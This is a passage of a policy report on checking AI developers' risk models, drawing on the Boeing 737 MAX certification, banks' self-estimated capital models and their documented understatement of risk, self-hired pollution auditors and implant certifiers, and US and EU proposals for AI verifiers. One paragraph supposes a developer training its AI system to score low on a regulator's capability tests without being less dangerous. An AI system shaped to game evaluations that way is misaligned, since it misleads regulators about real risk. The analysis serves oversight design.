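The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and few regulators arrange one like it before they delegate. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and quality may slip once the comparison ends. The test also doesn't assess the design, and both aircraft that crashed could have matched the approved drawings perfectly and still had MCAS on board.

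By January 2024, the FAA was issuing every MAX's final certificate itself, but this did not prevent production errors. That month, a panel blew out of a months-old Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. An inspector at the end of the production line could not see behind the panel to notice that they were missing.

### Is delegation unavoidable?

Defenders of delegation argue that only the manufacturer has enough people who understand the aircraft, and the staffing figures support them. To replace Boeing's unit with its own staff, the FAA's oversight office would have had to grow more than thirtyfold and hire most of the recruits from the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and concludes that the amount of delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the regulator stays sufficiently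 involved.

Boeing's own people had asked about the single sensor, noticed the repeated activations and measured the slow reaction, so a shortage of expertise does not explain what went wrong on the MAX. Those three facts would have been enough for an outsider to see that the "hazardous" classification was doubtful. The international team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the missing information was simple.

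Hiring more government staff would not have fully solved the problem either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about protecting the 787 against lightning. It blames regulatory capture, and in a captured agency the specialists' findings may have little effect on decisions even if the agency employs enough specialists.

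Delegation is therefore much easier to defend for routine checks than for the few assumptions that determine the result. A regulator can let a company confirm that thousands of parts meet their specifications, while deciding for itself how quickly to assume pilots will react. In the hacking example, an AI regulator could likewise choose the experts who estimate the attackers' success rate. It would need far fewer people than a regulator that built the whole model, but they would have to be good enough to recognise which assumptions matter.

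## What happened when banks were allowed to use their own risk models?

When banks could hold less capital by estimating less risk, they tended to estimate less, and regulators have spent more than a decade limiting what banks may model. Bank regulation is the older regime closest to the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues sketch for AI. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, writes the method. Its standards have no legal force of their own, so national authorities turn them into binding rules. Those authorities also approve each bank's models, which the banks then run.

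In banking, the risk estimate leads to a capital requirement instead of a licence. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. More capital makes a bank safer but usually lowers the return on each dollar its shareholders invest. The requirement rises with the estimated risk, so a pessimistic estimate costs the bank money.

### A test with 250 chances a year

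In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard calculation of the capital that banks need against trading losses. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the committee agreed, provided that banks met strict risk-management standards. American regulators adopted the change in a rule published in the Federal Register (1996).

These models estimate *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. At the 99% level it is the amount v for which

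P(loss > v) = 0.01.

A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $30 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't show how much more, so the loss on that day could be $31 million or $3 billion.

To calculate its capital requirement, a bank estimates its value-at-risk over ten days and multiplies it by at least 3. A bank with a ten-day value-at-risk of $100 million therefore needs at least $300 million in capital. The multiplier depends on a *backtest* set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its one-day value-at-risk. If the model is accurate, these "exceptions" should occur on 1% of days, or 2.5 days out of 250 on average.

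| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses really exceed the estimate on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The test is good at catching bad models but much less reliable at catching mediocre ones. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee knew this, so it created a yellow zone, where the supervisor presumes that the multiplier should rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

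A higher multiplier alone does not remove the gain from a large understatement of risk. If the invented bank reports only half its true risk, $50 million, then even a multiplier of 4 gives a requirement of $200 million, below the $300 million that an honest bank would need. The supervisor would notice, because such a model would produce about 30 exceptions a year if trading results followed a bell curve. To remove the bank's gain, the supervisor would have to stop it using the model, which the 1996 framework allows in severe cases.

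Some large banks recorded dozens of exceptions (days when trading losses exceeded the model's estimate) in 2008 because they had fitted their models to calmer years. Regulators could at least see the failure in the figures within months.

### How Basel II rewarded low estimates

Loans are harder to test than trades. Under the committee's first agreement, from 1988, a bank needed capital of 8% of almost any company loan, whether the borrower was solid or close to failing. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD) and put it into a formula written by the committee:

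K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M.

K is the capital needed per euro lent. LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, R reflects how much borrowers tend to default together, and M adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse, then subtracts the loss expected in an average year.

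For a loan of €100 million over two and a half years, with a 45% loss on default, the original formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 2% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | €4.0 million |

Without an approved model, the bank would normally need €8 million. Lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the capital required by about a quarter.

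The committee fixed the formula and most of its constants, and banks supplied little more than the probability of default in the simpler version of the approach. German supervisors approved each model separately, and only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and small errors in a default estimate are hard to detect. If a bank estimates a 0.38% chance of default for each of 1,000 firms when the true chance is 0.51%, it will expect 3.8 defaults a year instead of 5.1. Even if the firms fail independently, the bank will see four or fewer defaults in about 42% of years.

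### The same borrowers, different answers

In 2012 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to rate the same list of governments, banks and companies. *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. When the banks estimated what share of a loan they would lose if a government defaulted, the middle half of their estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide for many of the governments.

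The committee then assumed that each of the 32 banks had capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets scaled by their estimated risk), and calculated how that ratio would change if the bank switched to the group's median estimates. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks. Across all 32, it would range from 7.8% to 11.8%. The calculation changed only the estimates for loans to governments, banks and large companies, so differences in estimates for mortgages and other loans could widen this range.

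This is a problem for any plan to compare AI risk estimates with a fixed limit. A regulator could tell which of two systems is more dangerous if the estimates agreed only on the ranking. But to check a system against a limit, it would need agreement on the level of risk, and the banks disagreed about the level.

Stricter guidelines would help only partly. In a second RCAP report (2013), 17 banks modelled the same trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the mean. When supervisors required the banks to use the same length of data history and make the same two other technical choices, differences in value-at-risk shrank by about a third. The remaining differences came from how the banks calculated the past profits and losses of identical positions.

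Banks reply that some variation reflects real differences, and much of it does. The Basel Committee looked at more than 100 banks' actual loans and found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from what they owned. A bank that lends mostly against houses should have a lower average than one that lends to start-ups. Lenders may also know different things about the same borrower. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace disagreement between lenders partly to their models, but also to private information and incentives.

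Differences in assets cannot explain why banks disagree about the risk of identical portfolios, although private information might explain some of the disagreement. An outlying estimate is not necessarily wrong, because nobody knows the true risk. The committee wants some variety in models, since banks with identical models might all sell the same assets at once. To show that banks skew their estimates in their own favor, a researcher has to find that the estimates differ in ways that match the banks' incentives.

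### Did the incentive matter?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's national loan register to test what happened when banks were allowed to use their own risk models. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose to do so. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a firm could have a loan from one bank whose model was already approved for that loan and another from a bank whose model was still awaiting approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold against the loan.

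Banks' estimates of default rates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold. At the median estimate, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, and the banks charged similar or higher interest rates, which suggests they knew the loans were no safer. If the 45 banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans covered by their models, an increase of 76%.

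The same banks' estimates showed no such bias for loans whose capital requirement did not yet depend on those estimates. The bias was also larger at banks with little capital to spare, and under the advanced version of the approach, which gave banks more discretion. Selection is unlikely to explain the bias, because banks had to start with models that performed well and were based on plenty of data.

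The bias appeared when banks issued new loans; approval did not lead them to revise the figures on existing ones. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing fraud. One possible explanation for the bias is that supervisors cannot easily verify a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers, and a bank has less reason to record those doubts once doing so raises its capital requirement. An inspector looking for altered figures might therefore find none.

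The American evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks share. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 very large banks' risk estimates for the same loan in the same quarter, using 14,870 credit facilities between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference in the estimated chance of default reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

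Banks short of capital still gave more optimistic estimates after Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. The weaker banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well. The comparison is limited because, on average, only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on each loan, so the benchmark was often one other bank's estimate. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), keeps the main result.

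Not all disagreement was bias of this kind. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine big American banks gave very different risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. An AI regulator could offset uniform optimism by lowering the limit, but large differences without a consistent direction are harder to handle.

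### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase was a cruder example in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. In December 2011, management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio to do this would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013). They bought offsetting positions instead, and by March 2012 the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion.

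In January 2012 a credit derivatives portfolio at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days. The office's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk, and they rushed in a new one while the limit was still in breach. Reported value-at-risk fell by half, which ended the breach and made room for more trading. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the bank should have obtained its supervisor's approval for the new model but did not. The model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors. JPMorgan's own inquiry found a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank went back to the old model in May, and by the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

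In February, a different model's estimate of how much the bank's portfolio could lose in a very bad year jumped to $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, because the traders bought another $40 billion of positions in March. But it was right about the scale of the danger and came early enough for the bank to stop those purchases. As at Fukushima, the company had an alarming estimate that nobody was obliged to act on.

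The case also supports barring AI developers from changing their risk models while an estimate is over the limit, unless the regulator agrees. JPMorgan was subject to a similar rule and broke it. Its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received almost no information about the portfolio before newspapers reported the trades in April.

### Floors, limits and inspections

The committee completed its main reforms in December 2017. The best known is the *output floor*. A bank with approved models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standard method, and the total it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard result. Suppose a bank's models give €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its capital requirement, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

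The floor was set at 72.5% as a compromise between countries that wanted banks' models to count for more and countries that wanted tighter constraints (Bundesbank, 2018). It is crude, because it also penalises a bank whose loans are safe, and it does nothing about a bank whose models understate its risk but give a result above the floor. However, it limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to prove that the model is bad.

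The committee also restricted what banks may model. They can no longer use their own models for most shareholdings. For loans to other banks and large companies, where defaults are rare, they may estimate the probability of default but not the loss that follows. The estimated probability for any company must be at least 0.05% a year. For trading, the committee replaced value-at-risk with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days, and supervisors now approve models separately for each trading desk. A separate leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of estimated risk.

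Closer inspection has also helped. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks. The corrections raised those banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. Supervisors had already approved the models, so approval alone had not been enough to catch the errors.

Countries have adopted these repairs at different speeds:

| | Use of banks' own credit models | Floor, as a share of the standard result | New rules for trading risk |
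|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed within the new limits since January 2025 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032 | Postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Older rules until the end of 2026, new limits from January 2027 | Starts in January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030 | January 2027, or January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | The largest banks calculate capital with their models and by a standard method, and must meet the stricter result | In effect, 100% | Under revision |

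In 2023, American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own credit models to set capital requirements. The full proposal would have raised requirements considerably, and banks campaigned hard against it. A new proposal in March 2026 would lower requirements overall but still drop the credit models. The United States, which has the strictest floor, has moved furthest towards abandoning the models, partly because banks gain little from an expensive model when the standard method sets the requirement anyway.

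### When the supervisor runs the model

As an alternative to relying on banks' models, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses its own models each year to estimate how a hypothetical severe recession would affect the largest banks. The practice began in 2009, during the financial crisis, when the Fed and other regulators tested 19 banks and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The regulators published the results for each bank, which helped restore confidence in the banking system.

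In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third, and commercial property lost 30% of its value. The 22 banks supplied detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed calculated each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Together the banks lost about $550 billion, and their main capital ratio fell from 13.4% to a low of 11.6%.

A bank's stress test result determines part of its capital requirement. Suppose its capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over the next year. Its "stress capital buffer", which cannot be less than 2.5%, is 3.5% + 0.5% = 4%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% gives a requirement of 8.5%, before any surcharge for very large banks.

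This removes the incentive that German and American researchers found in banks' own estimates, because the bank supplies data but no longer chooses the probabilities. It also makes the banks comparable, since each faces the same recession and equations. The results then depend heavily on the scenarios the Fed chooses. The main severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had interest rates near zero or falling towards it. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had grown so fast that it was not due for its first test until 2024, but a test based on a recession with falling rates would probably have missed its main weakness anyway.

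For years the Fed published the scenarios and a general description of its models but withheld the full equations. It argued mainly that banks would otherwise shape their portfolios to suit the models. If the equations underestimated losses on one type of loan, every bank would have a reason to make more of those loans, which would make the error more dangerous.

Full disclosure has a discouraging precedent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that support much of the American mortgage market, published its stress model in detail in 2001 and then barely updated it. Both companies were still passing the test in 2008, the year the government had to rescue them. But much of that failure came from not updating the model, and a regulator can revise a model it has published.

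Opponents of secrecy point out that a hidden model can contain mistakes that no outsider can find. Banks also complain that their requirements jump from year to year for reasons they cannot check or plan for. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Fed, arguing that it had to seek public comment on the models and scenarios because they set binding requirements.

The Fed has largely accepted the case for openness. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years to make capital requirements steadier. In October it published its models for comment and proposed consulting the public on the scenarios every year, and on important changes to the models before using them. Michael Barr, a governor who previously led the Fed's bank supervision, voted against the October proposals, warning that they would weaken the test and make it easier to game. In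 February 2026 the Fed froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct the models in response to comments.

Consultation should expose errors, but it also slows revision, and delay would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than for the Fed. An AI regulator would also face the gaming problem. A developer that knew exactly which capability tests fed the regulator's model could train its system to score low on those tests without making it less dangerous. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the model's structure and the reasoning behind it but keep the test questions secret.

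### What a backtest cannot do for AI

Regulators discovered the faults in banks' models because banks lose money often, so predictions could be compared with actual losses. A trading model's forecasts can be checked every trading day, about 250 times a year, and a loan register records thousands of defaults. AI catastrophes provide no comparable data, so regulators cannot use the most useful check from banking to test models of those risks.

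If a bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk on 5% of days instead of 1%, the chance that it will leave the green zone within a year is 99.5%, according to the table of probabilities that the Basel Committee published with the backtest. An AI developer would make the same error by putting the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%. There would then be a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and by that time the developer will have replaced the system many times. If a catastrophe does happen, the regulator will learn of the error too late to prevent it.

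Regulators could apply some of the banking checks to AI risk models without waiting for a catastrophe. A regulator could ask several developers to estimate the risks of the same hypothetical AI system and compare their estimates, as the committee did with its list of borrowers. It could also test the parts of a risk model that deal with frequent events. In the hacking example, it could measure how often attackers succeeded with the AI system after release, if enough victims reported break-ins and investigators could tell which attackers had used the system. Neither check would show whether the estimate for the rarest and worst outcomes was right.

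Basel II allowed banks to use their own models of "operational" losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, where a few enormous cases can matter more than all the others together. An AI catastrophe has more in common with these losses than with those from a bad day's trading. Banks pooled their records to get more data, but their models still produced results that supervisors could not compare. In 2017 the Basel Committee withdrew permission to use these models for capital requirements and replaced them with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses.

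## Who should check a developer's risk model?

The best checker for a developer's risk model is a body that the developer neither picks nor pays and that has a legal right to see the evidence. Private bodies could do much of the checking if they met these conditions. However, the main American bills and the EU's Code of Practice all let the developer hire its own checker. The strongest evidence against this practice comes from polluting factories in India.

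### When the factory hires its own auditor

In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A separate team repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

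Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were much more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

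The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than factories usually paid, so some auditors may have measured properly because they could now afford to. The recheck is the hardest part to copy for AI, because nobody can measure the true yearly chance of a catastrophe the way a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney. In the hacking example, a second team could repeat the capability tests and question new experts, but this would expose a convenient estimate of 7% only if the new panel disagreed by more than honest panels normally do.

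### Breast implants and announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required a certificate from a notified body, and PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to provide it. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 when they followed up reports that implants were rupturing. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

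Who paid the certifier may matter less here than in Gujarat. A publicly paid certifier would probably also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits and looked only at what PIP chose to show. The EU's reforms dealt mainly with these weak inspections. Since the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 took effect, notified bodies have had to test samples and make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Joint teams of national and EU experts also examine the notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The stricter standards also left too few certifiers for the work, and in 2023 the EU gave the makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. An AI law that licensed only excellent verifiers could cause similar delays.

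### How often would a regulator need to recheck?

Rechecks deter a private verifier only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $25 million in future fees, and finds that one of them has understated its risk. If it reports this, the client leaves and the verifier keeps $50 million of business. If it stays silent, it keeps all $75 million unless the regulator rechecks the work, in which case it loses its licence and everything with it. With a probability *q* of a recheck, silence is worth

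$75 million × (1 − *q*),

which falls below $50 million only when *q* is greater than one third. With *n* equal clients, the regulator must recheck more than one case in *n*.

| Verifier's clients | Share of cases the regulator must recheck |
|---|---|
| 15 | More than 7% |
| 3 | More than 33% |
| 1 | No share is enough |

A verifier with only one client would lose all its business if an honest report drove that client away, which is as much as it would lose if it were caught filing a false one. This calculation assumes that verifiers care only about money and that a recheck always finds the problem. Fines and professional pride would make honesty more likely, while imperfect rechecks would make it less likely. A market with perhaps ten large AI developers will have many verifiers with few clients, near the bottom of this table. Having the regulator assign and pay verifiers, so that clients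 can't threaten to leave, is therefore more important for AI than it was for Gujarat's factories.

### When should public staff do the checking?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who audits nine industries, mostly in the United States, including aviation, medical software, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. From these cases it derives a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor. A government should first judge how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The government should then ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, which favours private firms when there are many audits to do. Finally, it should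 choose the auditor that best fits those answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

Risk models fall on both sides of this division. The paper treats a company's risk assessments and thresholds as part of governance, which would leave them to private auditors. But by the paper's own criteria, a model of a catastrophic cyberattack is a critical case, because the risk is uncertain, the scenario is sensitive, and governments have the best intelligence on attackers. A sensible compromise would have private auditors check the documents and calculations, and public staff check the few decisive assumptions.

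The nine cases show what governments do, but the study did not measure whether their approaches work. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, although Boeing's own employees approved much of the analysis behind the 737 MAX.

The staffing estimates scale the number of public auditors in each industry to an American AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, its approximate size in 2024.

| Audit regime | Public staff on audits | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
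|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, telecoms devices, accounting | 30 or fewer | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as critical as nuclear power or aviation. They call the figures rough, and revenue is a poor guide to workload because a company can double its sales without releasing more models. But counting tasks gives a similar answer. They expect a single threat to need up to a dozen auditors, so five threats at ten developers would take up to 600 people if every team worked at once, or up to 60 if one team per threat visited the developers in turn.

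Government AI institutes already do some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 and has over 100 technical staff, so it is probably large enough to run rotating teams. It can measure dangerous capabilities and try to break a model's safeguards, but it needs developers' consent and cannot stop a release. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement with developers. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but too few specialists. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives it technical help and also works with the British institute.

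### The case for competing verifiers

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would protect developers from some lawsuits. Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a similar system of independent verification organisations. Government would decide the outcome it wants, and the verifiers would compete to find the best way to check for it.

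A private verifier can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, and it can change its tests in weeks, whereas a new regulation can take years. Several verifiers with different methods are also less likely to all miss a risk than a single agency is to miss it. The Basel Committee wanted some variety in banks' models for a similar reason.

But the benefits depend on who hires the verifiers. In Gujarat, auditors already competed with each other to please factories. If the regulator assigned the work and paid for it from a levy on developers, verifiers would have to compete on quality, at least as the regulator judged it. The regulator would therefore need to be competent, since a poorly staffed agency might reward a polished report over a good one.

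Critics also worry that certification favours established companies, which can spread its cost over larger sales. The disadvantage to small developers is greatest when a certificate brings legal protection, because those that could not afford one would face lawsuits that their larger rivals avoid. A law can avoid most of this problem by requiring outside checks only of the largest companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

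The main American bill on verifiers, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes that approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It sorts developers into three cumulative tiers and measures the money over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
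| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year, and normally report the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

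The annual audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The verifier, however, has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, the verifier must submit its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must find them adequate. Once licensed, it can demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report before an official sees it.

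The standard requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A verifier could hardly apply this without some kind of risk model, although the bill never requires the developer to build one. The test could also be very permissive. If a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $20 billion, a simple comparison of expected values would allow a yearly chance of disaster of almost 25%. The definition doesn't rule that out, though the Under Secretary's regulations might.

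A verifier that finds a model below the standard recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them. Under the bill, regulations will determine when corrections become compulsory. If the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

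These are strong powers for an emergency, but the bill requires no approval before release. A model can fail the benefits test without posing an imminent danger, and the Secretary could not use an emergency order to stop such a model.

The arrangements for verifiers include some of Gujarat's remedies but omit the most important, since the developer chooses its verifier. The bill forbids tying an auditor's fee to the result of the annual audit, and leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to regulations. The Under Secretary may, but need not, order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the repeated measurements in Gujarat. A verifier loses its licence if models it has approved turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

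Losing its licence is nearly the only penalty a verifier faces. The bill sets no fine for misleading the government, and it protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would agree to assess a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But under a rule like this, the women who sued TÜV over PIP's implants could not have won by proving negligence.

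The Under Secretary's office would also have a lot of work. It would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, verifiers and model changes, and would then license the verifiers, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. The bill's only funding is registration fees, which cover the cost of the register. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the agency that would have done most of this work. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

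The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the bill would override state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act where they deal with transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. If the federal office proved too weak to do its job, states could not regulate those subjects in its place.

### Rival American proposals

In October 2026, news emerged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe a draft that resembles the FRONTIER Act but makes it harder for the government to stop a model.

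| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checkers | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays them | Developers pay auditors; regulations govern verifiers' funding | Developers may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
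| State laws | Overrides those on the same subjects | Overrides some |

The most important difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is when a court gets involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must normally hear the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer can generally go to court only after the order becomes final. Under Anthropic's draft, the department must persuade a court before anything stops. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could also delay action in an emergency. Anthropic has reason to want this protection, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker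 than the FRONTIER Act. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than no law, because it would displace state rules.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has called for government review of AI models. Such a review would remove the problem of developers hiring their own checkers, but the United States would first need to build the staff that Stein and colleagues describe.

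Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, the new version would override only less strict state laws and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trahan may no longer need his support in the House. But the Democrats are still four seats short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and any bill that has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

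### External evaluators under the EU's Code

Unlike the American bills, the EU's Code of Practice already applies to the companies that signed it. Its safety chapter normally requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model before release. The company may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company must also give the AI Office any reports from external evaluators, or explain why it used none.

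This duty covers evaluations of the AI system, but not the risk model built on them. In the hacking example, an outsider would check how many exercises the system solved. The Code doesn't require an independent reviewer to examine why the developer's experts turned that score into a success rate of 7% instead of 10%.

The AI Office is now working out who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop in July 2026, where the Commission proposed scoring evaluators on both criteria. Evaluators should know the particular danger they are testing for, have tested models before, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended, which suggests the field is small but has more than two or three firms. Some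 of those organisations could later be scored, so the office should treat their advice on the criteria with some caution.

A public score would make it harder for a company to hire a weak evaluator, but the company could still choose the most lenient of the well-qualified ones. It is also hard for evaluators to be financially independent of the developers who pay them. The European Commission says its views may change as the field develops.

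### METR's reviews of Anthropic

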